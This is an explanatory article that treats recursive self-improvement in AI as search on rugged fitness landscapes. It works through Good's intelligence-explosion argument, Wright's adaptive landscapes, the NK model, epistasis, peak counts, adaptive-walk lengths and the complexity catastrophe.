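# Recursive self-improvement as search on rugged fitness landscapes

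## Self-improvement described as a search

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. The idea is discussed mostly in artificial intelligence, where AI systems already write code and produce training data for their successors. Nobody knows whether such a process would run out of improvements early, continue ever more slowly, or accelerate because each improvement brings the next one sooner.

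Self-improvement by an AI system can be treated as a step-by-step search through a space of possible designs. Biologists have thought about such searches since the 1930s, because an evolving species performs one, and theorists have derived exact results about how far such a search gets before it stops. How well those results apply to AI depends on how closely self-improvement resembles the searches that the biologists had in mind.

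### Good's intelligence explosion

The hypothesis goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected that once people had built one ultraintelligent machine, such machines would design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes his argument, which starts from a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

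According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the later term "recursive self-improvement" its meaning in the 2000s: self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, and not merely its performance on some task. Software can improve itself without getting better at improving. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If it is run on its own code, it might become 20% faster. A second pass might add 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. The program still uses only the optimization techniques it started with. Buying more memory doesn't count as recursive in Yampolskiy's scheme either, though engineering a faster type of memory would.

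*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) restates the definition in terms that could be measured. A system shows positive "recursive gain" when it helps build a successor that is more efficient at improving, meaning the successor needs less work for a further gain of similar size or makes a larger gain with the same resources. The process counts as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

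*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. It doesn't require an isolated program rewriting itself. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think a mild form is plausibly already under way, in which AI models help create or select the training data for the next generation.

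### Wright's landscape

The biological half of the story starts in the summer of 1932, when more than five hundred scientists met in Ithaca, New York, for the Sixth International Congress of Genetics. *Adaptive multiscapes* recounts that speakers in the session on evolution were asked to present their results without equations. The geneticist Sewall Wright, one of those speakers, drew hills instead.

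*Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) examines Wright's original paper, which starts from the number of possible organisms. Geneticists of the time guessed that a higher organism had a thousand genes or more, and Wright calculated that the possible combinations of gene variants far outnumber the particles in the universe. A species has only a tiny fraction of these combinations at any moment. To show how the combinations are connected, Wright drew a small case with five genes of two variants each, which gives 32 combinations. Each combination is one gene change away from five others and two changes away from ten.

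Wright then gave each combination a height, its adaptive value, and argued that the field must contain an enormous number of separate peaks. He wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak". Higher peaks may exist elsewhere, but valleys lie in between, and selection works against every step down. Wright concluded that a species can keep evolving only if something weakens the effect of selection. He proposed that chance changes could do this in small, partly separate local populations, some of which might come within reach of a higher peak. Biologists have still not settled how often that happens in nature.

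The modern version drops the hills and keeps the structure. A fitness landscape consists of a set of designs, a rule saying which designs are one step apart, and a number *f*(*x*), the fitness, for each design *x*. A design *x* is a local optimum, or peak, if no single permitted step improves it:

*f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every design *y* that is one step from *x*.

The global optimum is the best design in the whole space, so the same inequality holds there for every *y* at any distance. Whether a design is a peak depends on the step rule. If a searcher may change two parts at once instead of one, some peaks stop being peaks, although no fitness value has changed.

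Pigliucci questions whether getting from peak to peak is a problem for evolution at all. Selection may simply remove organisms that are not good enough, and a species does not need to find the best possible form. This seems fair for species, but it has much less force for AI, where developers want to find the next peak and spend a great deal of money looking for it. Wright's problem of moving between peaks may therefore fit engineering better than biology.

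### Putting an AI system on the landscape

The translation goes roughly like this:

| | Evolving species | Self-improving AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A combination of gene variants | Code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) and training method |
| Step | A change to one gene | An edit to the code, a retraining, or a redesign |
| Fitness | Reproductive success | Ability at a task, or ability to improve designs |
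| Searcher | A population under mutation and selection | The current AI system, with whatever people and tools take part |

The set of designs is even larger than Wright's. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, counts the programs that fit into one terabyte of memory, a number with about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of those programs crash or loop forever, so blind sampling is hopeless and success depends on how the searcher picks its next step.

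Steps in AI self-improvement vary widely in size. Changing one line of a program resembles a mutation. Training a new model with a new method can change almost everything at once, and it's not obvious that "neighbouring design" means much in that case. Anyone who applies a landscape result to AI has to say which kind of step they mean.

Fitness is also hard to define, because a landscape needs a single number for each design and AI systems have many abilities. Yampolskiy asks how one would rank two programs if one is better at chess and the other at poker. Genewein and colleagues list measurement as a possible bottleneck, because self-improvement may stall or degenerate without a scalable way to score general ability beyond the human level. In that case, the system could stall without being at a peak, because it would fail to recognise better designs even if they were one step away.

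Even with perfect measurements, a search would have two quantities to track, a system's ability at a task and its ability to improve designs. Yampolskiy's self-optimizing program gains some ability at its task but little or no ability to improve designs. The fitness landscapes for these two abilities may have peaks in different places.

The searcher is where the analogy changes most. In the standard biological picture, a rule from outside decides which steps are available. Genes mutate, and the rule is the same wherever the species happens to be. A self-improving AI system is itself a point on the landscape, and it generates its own next steps. Harris puts this into mathematics by giving every program *m* a set of probabilities *Q*<sub>*nm*</sub>, each the chance that *m* produces program *n* as its successor. The program itself fixes these probabilities. Its successors may have little in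 common with it, whereas biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. (Biology has a faint counterpart in what researchers call evolvability, the capacity to evolve, which can itself evolve.)

When the system moves to a new design, the fitness of each design stays the same, but the paths available to the system change. A strong searcher may easily improve on a design that would trap a weak one. But if a system can find no improvement on its current design, its ability to search also stops improving. Without help from people, new hardware or luck, it is no more likely to find an improvement later than it is now.

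Harris's results show that self-design alone does not guarantee rising fitness. In his model, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and that allocation is the program's fitness. A line of programs in which each produces exactly one successor can have any sequence of fitness values, including one that shrinks to zero. Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest *reachable* value if he also assumes that fitness has an upper bound and that every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. The theorem does not establish how high that value is.

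### The stalling argument

Wright's worry, carried over to AI, gives an argument that self-improvement will end early. It has four premises.

- **S1.** The parts of a design interact strongly, so whether a change to one part helps depends on the state of many others.
- **S2.** The system changes itself by small steps and keeps a step only if it helps.
- **S3.** Such steps end soon, at a peak far below the best design.
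- **S4.** Interactions multiply as the system grows.

Biologists call it epistasis when the effect of one change depends on which others have been made. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review for cancer researchers, explains that without epistasis each change contributes a fixed amount, so the landscape is smooth and has one peak. A climber can reach that peak by accepting any improvement it finds. Epistasis can create false summits, which are lower peaks where no single change is an improvement.

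The record so far gives some reason to doubt that the parts of AI systems interact strongly enough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better training algorithms cut the computation needed for the same performance to about a third each year, and they attribute most of this to many incremental changes whose benefits accumulate. We would expect this pattern if S1 were false, or true only in a weak form. But human researchers made most of those changes, choosing which ones to combine and discarding the ones that clashed. The trend shows that AI designs had a lot of room for step-by-step improvement, but not that a system working alone on its own code would have found the same route.

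S2 describes some existing systems fairly well. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) sets out a loop in which a system proposes a change, evaluates it, and keeps it if it succeeds, and the modified system then takes part in the next cycle. But one of the survey's examples departs from S2. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and tests the results, keeps an archive of diverse earlier versions and can continue from several of them, so it doesn't have to climb from its current best design. If an AI system can redesign itself wholesale, the word "small" in S2 doesn't apply either.

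S3 is a mathematical claim about searches that satisfy S1 and S2, though it looks like a plain prediction. It covers both how long a search lasts and how high it ends, and neither determines the other. The claim holds on some landscapes and fails on others, which is why theorists went beyond Wright's drawing to models such as Stuart Kauffman's NK model, where they can set the amount of interaction and calculate the results. Yampolskiy raises the possibility, without calculating anything, that if the landscape of intelligent designs has local maxima, an AI system may have to become temporarily less intelligent in order to progress. Harris likewise allows that less fit descendants could be a necessary step towards long-term success.

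If S4 is true, the landscape becomes harder to search as a system grows, so the argument describes a trend and not only a limit on one system. Without S4, a larger system might still stall, but perhaps at a higher fitness. S4 may not hold for engineered systems, because engineers try to divide large systems into parts that affect each other as little as possible.

*How to Break Through the Ceiling of Scientific Progress* (2026) applies Wright's picture to human science, with interdisciplinary synthesis playing roughly the role that the reshuffling of genes plays in evolution. Scientists get stuck but also get unstuck, so an argument that no searcher can escape being stuck would rule out much of the history of science. The stalling argument therefore needs S2, a real restriction on how the system searches, as much as it needs rugged terrain.

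### The acceleration argument, and a third outcome

The case for acceleration starts from the searcher instead of the terrain.

- **A1.** A better system searches better.
- **A2.** This gain outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement.
- **A3.** Much better designs exist, and the search can reach them.

Good gives a reason to believe A1 and then moves directly to the intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers was more careful. According to Yampolskiy, Chalmers showed by induction that a sequence of slightly better AI systems leads to superintelligence, provided that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next system. That condition is a strong form of A1. Chalmers also noted that it could fail if the abilities that developers manage to amplify have nothing to do with the ability to design better software.

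A2 concerns the size of the gain in search ability. A system could be a better searcher than its predecessor, as A1 requires, and still take longer to find its next improvement, because the easy ones have already been found. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of self-amplifying progress at the point where an increment in research ability yields enough future research productivity to outweigh the rising difficulty. This point is not a fixed level of intelligence, because two equally capable systems could fall on opposite sides of it if one faced harder problems.

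A3 claims both that much better designs exist and that a self-improving system can reach them. These claims need separate support, because designs the system cannot reach are no use to it. The first is fairly easy to believe. Yampolskiy accepts that physics puts an ultimate limit on computation but thinks that current systems are probably very far from it. On narrow tasks, the limit on performance can be close, as in checkers, where nobody can improve on perfect play. The second claim is harder to establish, and it conflicts directly with S3.

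S1 and A1 can both be true, since the terrain may be rugged and better systems may still cross it better. If they do so by taking larger steps or planning a route through a valley, A1 undermines S2 and weakens the stalling argument. If they only take the same small steps faster, A1 still holds, but the system reaches the same peak sooner. A process can also accelerate for years and then stall. Genewein and colleagues expect something like this in any finite system, where friction typically flattens explosive growth into an S-shaped curve.

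In a third possible outcome, improvement never stops and never speeds up. Yampolskiy mentions logarithmic returns, a possibility that Yudkowsky considered. If ability grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the first ten units of progress took about a thousand steps, the next ten would take about a million. No peak or upper limit would stop such a system, but an observer would soon have trouble telling it from a stalled one.

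Whether progress is slowing, though, depends on whether it is measured per step or over calendar time. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as further improvements take more and more work, if the amount of work done per month grows fast enough. For example, if a system needs ten times as many steps for each new gain but takes those steps a hundred times faster, it makes less progress per step but reaches each gain in a tenth of the time.

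## The NK model: how interactions between parts create peaks

The NK model generates random fitness landscapes with an adjustable amount of epistasis. Theorists can use it to count the peaks that Wright could only suppose existed. According to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025), Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed it in the late 1980s to study how rugged such landscapes are and how adaptive walks climb them. An adaptive walk is a sequence of single steps that each raise fitness, ending at a peak.

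### Building a landscape

A design in the NK model is a row of *N* parts, each in state 0 or 1. There are 2<sup>*N*</sup> designs, and a step changes the state of one part. Every part makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own state and on the states of *K* other parts. The fitness of the design is the average contribution:

*F*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> and the states of *K* other parts), with *i* running from 1 to *N*.

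To make a landscape, a modeller picks the *K* other parts that influence each part, then gives each part a table of its possible contributions to fitness. Each table has 2<sup>*K*+1</sup> entries, one for every combination of states of the part and the *K* parts that influence it (Reia and Campos, 2020, *Analysis of statistical correlations between properties of adaptive walks in fitness landscapes*). The modeller fills each entry with a random number, usually between 0 and 1, and never changes it. With *N* = 16 and *K* = 5, 1,024 random numbers determine the fitness of all 65,536 designs.

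The random numbers stand in for unknown details. Physicists who study disordered materials had already used this method, and Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, see their influence in Kauffman's construction. Because the numbers are random, the results describe what is typical for a given *N* and *K*, and a real organism or program may not be typical.

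At *K* = 0 there is no epistasis, and the single peak is the design with every part in its better state. If a walker starts with *d* parts in the worse state, it can correct them in any of *d*! orders, and every correction raises fitness.

At *K* = *N* − 1, every part influences every other. Changing one part selects a new entry in every table, so all *N* contributions take new random values and a design's fitness does not help predict that of its neighbours. Biologists call this the House of Cards model because a single mutation brings down what evolution had built. Hwang and colleagues cite measurements showing that the model exaggerates the ruggedness of real landscapes, but it is the easiest case to calculate.

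### A three-part example

Three parts are enough to trap a walker. Suppose *K* = 1, and each part depends on itself and the next part, with part 3 depending on part 1. A part contributes 0.9 if it and the next part are both 0, and 0.8 if both are 1. It contributes 0.1 if it is 0 and the next is 1, and 0.2 if it is 1 and the next is 0. (These values are for illustration. A real NK landscape would have random values and a separate table for each part.)

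| Design | Contributions of parts 1, 2 and 3 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 001 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 010 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 011 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 101 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 110 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 111 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 |

The peaks are 000, with a fitness of 0.90, and 111, with a fitness of 0.80. A walker at 111 has three possible steps, and each lowers its fitness to 0.37, because the changed part now disagrees with both of the others. The better design, 000, is three changes away, and a walker that accepts only improvements can't make the first of them. The other two would raise its fitness, from 0.37 to 0.40 and then to 0.90.

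Whether a walker ends up at 111 depends partly on how it chooses its steps. From 011, all three steps lead up, one to 111 and two towards 000. A *greedy* walker always takes the best available step, so it goes to 111 and stays there. A walker that picks at random among the improvements goes to 111 a third of the time. Over all eight starting designs, the greedy walker ends at 111, the lower peak, half the time, and the random walker ends there a quarter of the time.

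### Which interactions create peaks

Only some kinds of epistasis can trap a walker. The table shows the kinds that biologists distinguish, with made-up fitness values for two parts that both start in state 0.

| Kind of epistasis | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | Effect of changing part 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | +1 in either case |
| Magnitude | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | +1 before part 2 changes, +3 after |
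| Sign | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 before part 2 changes, +1 after |
| Reciprocal sign | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 before part 2 changes, +2 after |

In magnitude epistasis, the size of a change's effect varies, but a helpful change stays helpful. In sign epistasis, the same change helps in one setting and harms in another. In reciprocal sign epistasis, this is true of both parts. In the last row, changing part 2 also lowers fitness on its own (−1) but raises it after part 1 has changed (+3). That row has two peaks, 00 and 11. In the row for simple sign epistasis, a walker only has to make the changes in the right order to reach the peak.

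The kind of epistasis between two parts can depend on a third. In the three-part example, parts 1 and 2 show reciprocal sign epistasis when part 3 is 1. When part 3 is 0, changing either one lowers fitness, and the state of the other affects only how much.

A landscape without ties cannot have two peaks unless it contains reciprocal sign epistasis. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) credits Poelwijk and colleagues with the proof. To see why, take two peaks and, among all step-by-step routes between them, choose the one whose lowest point is highest. Call the lowest design on this route *m*. The designs just before and just after *m* are both higher, and each differs from *m* in one part, say part 1 for one and part 2 for the other. If the design that differs from *m* in both parts were also higher than *m*, the route could pass through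 it instead and would have a higher lowest point, which contradicts the choice of route. So that design must be lower than *m*. The four designs therefore form a square with reciprocal sign epistasis, in which the two high corners are diagonally opposite each other and so are the two low ones.

Later proofs showed that a landscape with *P* peaks contains at least *P* − 1 such squares. However, Srivastava and colleagues report that when some changes have no effect on fitness, several peaks can exist even though no pair of single changes shows sign epistasis.

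The converse is false, because a third part may offer a way round. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) contains an example of this kind, and it is easy to build one with numbers. Let the eight three-part designs have these fitness values:

| 100 | 010 | 000 | 001 | 011 | 101 | 111 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A walker can get from 000 to 110 by improving at every step, even though changing part 1 alone lowers its fitness to 1 and changing part 2 alone lowers it to 2. It can change part 3 first (fitness 4), then part 1 (6), then part 2 (7), and finally change part 3 back (8). The landscape's only peak is 110.

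Srivastava and colleagues describe a result in which a landscape with a large number of parts has only one peak, even though nearly every pair of parts shows reciprocal sign epistasis however the other parts are set. But if a landscape has reciprocal sign epistasis and no other sign epistasis, it has at least two peaks. Nobody has found a general condition that guarantees a given number of peaks.

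So premise S1 of the stalling argument, strong interaction, does not by itself guarantee multiple peaks. An engineer may find two changes to an AI system that each do harm alone but help together. This is reciprocal sign epistasis, which makes a second peak possible, but some third change could still open an uphill route.

### Interactions tighten as a walker climbs

In *The Changing Geometry of a Fitness Landscape Along an Adaptive Walk*, Greene and Crona (2014) found that sign epistasis between successive steps becomes more common further along an adaptive walk. They simulated walks on NK landscapes and on a second family of random landscapes. For each pair of successive steps, they checked whether the same two changes would also have been uphill in the opposite order. If not, the pair shows sign epistasis.

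Their explanation is regression to the mean. A walker that has climbed for a while sits on unusually good random draws, and any change replaces some of them with fresh draws that are merely average. Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007), in *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?*, give an exact version of this, which they credit to Weinberger. If contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1, the neighbours of designs with fitness *f* have an average fitness of

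(1 − (*K* + 1)/*N*) *f* + ((*K* + 1)/*N*) × 0.5.

One change replaces, on average, a fraction (*K* + 1)/*N* of the contributions. With *N* = 16 and *K* = 5, the neighbours of a design with fitness 0.5 also average 0.5, but the neighbours of a design with fitness 0.8 average only 0.69. With *K* = 0, the neighbours of the second design would average 0.78.

This weakens one piece of evidence against S1. Genewein and colleagues describe how small improvements in training algorithms have accumulated, but a rugged landscape would produce a similar record if AI developers were still near the bottom, where most combinations of improvements work.

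### Counting the peaks

At *K* = *N* − 1 the expected number of peaks follows from a short argument, which appears in Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*. A peak has to beat its *N* neighbours, and the fitness values of these *N* + 1 designs are independent draws from the same distribution. Each of them is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that a given design is a peak is 1/(*N* + 1). With 2<sup>*N*</sup> designs, the expected number of peaks is

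2<sup>*N*</sup>/(*N* + 1).

For *N* = 16 this comes to about 3,855 peaks, and for *N* = 100 to about 10<sup>28</sup>.

Hwang and colleagues think the formula settles an old disagreement between Wright and the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Fisher doubted that Wright's peaks would be a problem, because in a space with very many directions at least one should lead up. He was right that peaks become a smaller fraction of all designs as *N* grows. But the number of designs grows faster than that fraction shrinks, so the number of peaks still rises steeply, as Wright had supposed.

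Between the two extremes, researchers can build a landscape and count its peaks. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (Reia and Fontanari, 2016) reports the count for one landscape with *N* = 16 and *K* = 5, in which the parts form a ring and each depends on the five to its right. That landscape had 296 peaks, or one for every 221 designs. With fitness scaled so that the global optimum is 1, the other peaks averaged 0.81 and all designs averaged 0.60, so a typical peak was about halfway from an average design to the best one.

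These figures come from a single landscape that Reia and Fontanari used to test groups of cooperating searchers. Another landscape drawn with the same *N* and *K* would give somewhat different figures. The average over peaks can also understate how high a walker should expect to end. Nowak and Krug calculated that, for *K* = *N* − 1, both greedy and random uphill walks end on better peaks than a peak picked at random.

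A formula now covers the whole range of *K*, at least for landscapes where no group of parts interacts more than any other. Hwang and colleagues derived it for one version of the NK model. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, proved that it holds for a much broader class of landscapes with normally distributed fitness. Besides *N*, it needs only one number, γ, which is the correlation between the effect of a change and the effect of the same change after one other part has changed. The expected number of peaks is

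2<sup>*N*</sup> ∫ φ(*z*) [Φ(*z*√((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)))]<sup>*N*</sup> d*z*,

where the integral runs over all *z*, φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(*z*) is the area under that curve to the left of *z*.

In an NK landscape, γ equals (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1). At *K* = 0 this is 1, so changes have the same effect everywhere and the formula gives one peak. At *K* = *N* − 1 it is 0, and the formula gives 2<sup>*N*</sup>/(*N* + 1) again. For *N* = 16 and *K* = 5, γ is 2/3 and the formula gives about 230 peaks. Reia and Fontanari counted 296. The difference may be chance, but their ring arrangement also tends to produce extra peaks.

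In principle, an AI developer could use the formula to estimate a landscape's ruggedness without mapping it. The developer would measure γ by testing the same modifications on many pairs of slightly different systems. But the estimate would hold only if the interactions had no particular structure, and interactions in engineered systems usually have some.

### How long a walk lasts

Adaptive walks are much shorter on rugged landscapes. At *K* = 0, a random starting design has about half its parts in the worse state, and each step corrects one of them, so a walk takes about *N*/2 steps.

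At *K* = *N* − 1, a walker that picks randomly among the improvements takes only about ln *N* steps before reaching a peak when *N* is large. If a fraction *p* of designs are fitter than the current one, each step lands on a random member of that group and so multiplies *p* by a random number between 0 and 1, whose natural logarithm is −1 on average. It therefore takes about ln *N* steps for *p* to fall to around 1/*N*, where the walk usually ends because the *N* neighbours are unlikely to include a fitter design.

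A greedy walker stops even sooner, after e − 1 ≈ 1.72 steps on average, however many parts there are. It almost always takes one step, to the best of its *N* neighbours. The new design has a fresh set of neighbours, and the walker takes a second step only if the best of these is fitter than the best of the previous set, which has a chance of 1/2. For a third step, the best designs from three successive sets must be in rising order of fitness, which has a chance of 1/6. A fourth step has a chance of 1/24. The expected number of steps is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + … = e − 1.

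With a thousand parts, a walk lasts about 500 steps on the smoothest landscape. On the most rugged one, it lasts about seven steps if the walker chooses at random and fewer than two if it is greedy.

Short walks can end higher than long ones. At *K* = *N* − 1, the greedy walker takes fewer steps than the random one and ends slightly higher, according to Nowak and Krug. They also tried a *reluctant* walker, which always takes the smallest available improvement. It took about *N*/2 steps on the same landscapes and ended lower than either. Walk lengths therefore support only the first half of premise S3, that the search ends soon. Finding how the height of the peaks changes with the size of the system requires a separate calculation.

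Walks are much longer when *K* is small compared with *N*. Suppose the parts are divided into blocks of *K* + 1, and each part interacts with every other part in its block and with none outside it. Each block is then a small House of Cards landscape, which the walker climbs independently of the others. A random uphill walk takes roughly (*N*/(*K* + 1)) ln(*K* + 1) steps. With a thousand parts in blocks of ten, this is about 230 steps. Adding more blocks of the same size lengthens the walk in proportion. Adding parts shortens the search only if each part also interacts with more of the others, as premise S4 supposes.

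### The pattern of interactions

Early work on the model treated *N* and *K* as nearly all that mattered. Hwang and colleagues quote Kauffman's view that the choice between neighbouring and randomly chosen partners "has almost no bearing on the lengths of walks to optima". They and others have since shown that the pattern of interactions considerably affects both the number of peaks and the walks.

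With *K* = 1 and *N* = 100, the expected number of peaks depends on which parts interact. If the parts form 50 separate pairs, each pair has 2<sup>2</sup>/3 = 4/3 peaks on average. Any combination of peaks in the pairs is a peak of the whole, so the expected total is (4/3)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1.8 million. If the parts form a ring and each depends on the next, with normally distributed contributions, the growth rate that Hwang and colleagues calculated gives roughly half a million peaks.

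A star pattern with the same *N* and *K* has at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> peaks, however many outer parts there are. In this pattern, *K* central parts influence all the others, and the outer parts don't influence one another. For each state of the centre, every outer part has one best setting, which a walker can find independently of the other outer parts, so there is at most one peak per state. A walker can still get trapped, because changing a central part spoils the settings of all the outer parts at once. In a large star, nearly all of the 2<sup>*K*</sup> candidates are peaks.

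Random partners give fewer peaks than blocks or rings. When *K* is large, and *N* much larger still, the fraction of designs that are peaks with random partners is roughly the square of the fraction with blocks. If one design in a thousand is a peak in a block landscape, only about one in a million is a peak in a comparable random one. As expected, walks in Nowak and Krug's simulations with 256 parts were longest and ended highest with random partners, and were shortest and ended lowest with blocks. With random partners and certain values of *K*, the reluctant walker even ended higher than the greedy one. Greed also led to the worse peak in the three-part example.

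Engineers divide systems into modules to make them easier to improve, even though the modular arrangement is the most rugged for a given *K*. One reason this can work is that they are usually also trying to reduce *K*, which the comparison between arrangements holds constant. Another is that the number of peaks is a poor measure of difficulty for a searcher that knows which parts form each module. In the landscape with 50 pairs, a searcher that tries all four settings of each pair in turn finds the global optimum within 200 tests, despite the 1.8 million peaks. It only has to be able to change two parts at once. Srivastava and colleagues argue more generally that the usual measures of a landscape's shape do not reliably indicate whether a population can reach its high peaks.

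Ghafari and colleagues varied two features of the interaction pattern separately while keeping the average amount of epistasis constant. Grouping the interactions into blocks raised the number of peaks, but only slightly compared with the full range from one peak to nearly 2<sup>*N*</sup>. Restricting the interactions to a subset of the parts could have a much larger effect. The number of peaks may rise a little if the subset is fairly large, because the same amount of interaction falls on fewer parts, but it drops sharply if the subset is small. In the most extreme case they considered, only about √*N* of the parts interact, and the number of peaks grows exponentially with √*N* instead of *N*.

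How rugged the landscape becomes as an AI system grows would therefore depend largely on what the new parts connect to. If each new part interacts with several earlier ones, peaks multiply as the system grows. If most new parts work independently, or depend only on a few central choices such as the training method, the system can grow much larger without its landscape becoming much more rugged, although those central choices may become very hard to change.

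## The complexity catastrophe: what falls as systems grow and what does not

In *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, Kauffman and Levin (1987) found that as the things under selection become more complex, the peaks an adaptive walk can reach fall towards the average fitness of all designs. They called this result "new, and surprising", and Kauffman later named it the complexity catastrophe. It provides the mathematical support for premises S3 and S4.

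The argument uses a landscape where the fitness of neighbouring designs is uncorrelated. Each design gets a random row of *N* zeros and ones, and its fitness is the fraction of ones, so the average is 0.5. A walk continues until the chance that a given neighbour is fitter drops to about 1/*N*. A larger *N* gives each design more neighbours, but it also makes neighbours with fitness well above 0.5 much rarer. Similarly, ten coin tosses give at least 60% heads more than a third of the time, but a thousand tosses almost never do. The growing rarity of fit neighbours outweighs their greater number, so walks end closer to 0.5 as *N* increases.

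Kauffman and Levin noted that the result is "not universal", because some landscapes with correlated neighbours escape it. It also needs a fitness measure that stays on the same scale as the system grows, such as a fraction or an average. (They describe a second limit too, in which mutations pull a population off its peak faster than selection can hold it there. An AI system that keeps a copy of its best version doesn't have that problem.)

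### Two claims under one name

Researchers use the name "complexity catastrophe" for two comparisons. In one, *K* rises while the number of parts, *N*, stays fixed, and in the other, *K* rises in proportion to *N*.

Kauffman's simulations with *N* = 96 are an example of the fixed-*N* comparison. *On the Expected Performance of Systems with Complex Interactions Among Components*, by Solow, Burnetas and colleagues, describes the results for contributions between 0 and 1. At *K* = 0 the single peak has an average fitness of 2/3. For larger *K*, up to about 8, the peaks are higher, and then they fall towards 1/2. Solow and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A larger *K* gives each part more possible contributions, including some very good ones, but it also creates more conflicts, because a state that suits one part lowers the contributions of others.

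At fixed *N*, however, the peaks never fall all the way to the average fitness of 0.5. With 96 parts that all affect one another, a randomly chosen peak still has a fitness of about 0.57. The peaks approach 0.5 only if *N* grows as well.

Growth in *N* alone does not cause this damage. In *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model*, Bull (2020) simulated climbs on landscapes for systems of 20 and 100 parts, with values of *K* from 0 to 15. For *K* above 6, the climbs ended at significantly higher fitness in the larger system.

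A landscape made of separate blocks shows why a small *K* prevents the catastrophe. Its fitness is the average over the blocks, and adding more blocks of the same kind leaves that average where it was. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, gives an approximation for the average height of a peak when *K* is large:

μ + σ √(2 ln(*K* + 1)/(*K* + 1)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a single contribution. *N* does not appear in it.

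For blocks, the average over all peaks can be calculated exactly. The table uses contributions from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an average design has a fitness of 0.

| Parts per block (*K* + 1) | Average fitness of a peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

These values are the same for a system of a thousand parts and a system of a million. If a system grew from a thousand parts to a million while its blocks grew from five parts to ten, its peaks would fall only from 0.57 to 0.50. Premise S4 therefore requires each part to interact with more and more others as the system grows, and that number must rise a lot before the peaks become poor.

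A small *K* keeps the peaks high, but the best design can still be hard to find. Altenberg reports that if each part interacts with its nearest neighbours in the row, a known method finds the global optimum in a number of steps proportional to 2<sup>*K*</sup>*N*. If the partners are random, the problem is NP-complete from *K* = 2 upwards, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

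### When every part affects every other

At *K* = *N* − 1, one formula gives both the height of a typical peak and the height of the best design. Suppose again that the contributions are standard normal. A design's fitness is the average of *N* of them, so its standard deviation is 1/√*N*.

The chance that a standard normal number exceeds *t* shrinks roughly like e<sup>−*t*²/2</sup>. The highest of *m* such numbers lies near the value of *t* where this chance is 1/*m*, which is √(2 ln *m*). Multiplying by the standard deviation gives the approximate fitness of the best of *m* designs:

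√(2 ln *m* / *N*).

A peak is the best of *N* + 1 designs (itself and its *N* neighbours), while the global optimum is the best of all 2<sup>*N*</sup>. Since ln 2<sup>*N*</sup> = *N* ln 2, the *N* cancels and leaves √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, whatever the size of the system.

| Parts (*N*) | Typical peak | Global optimum | Peak as a share of the optimum | Sum of all contributions at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
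| 100 | 0.30 | 1.18 | 26% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.18 | 10% | 118 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.18 | 4% | 429 |

The formula slightly overestimates when *m* is small (the exact average for a peak at *N* = 100 is 0.25), but the pattern is right. As systems grow, the fitness of local peaks falls towards the average, while the fitness of the best design stays the same. The catastrophe occurs because local search tests only a small number of designs, so it isn't evidence against the existence of much better ones.

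Interactions between parts raise the fitness of the best possible design. Without them, the best design has an average fitness of 0.56, because each part contributes the better of only two numbers. When every part affects every other, the best design is about twice as fit, but a walker ends up at a lower fitness than it would without interactions. This supports premise A3's claim that much better designs exist, but makes its claim about reaching them harder to believe.

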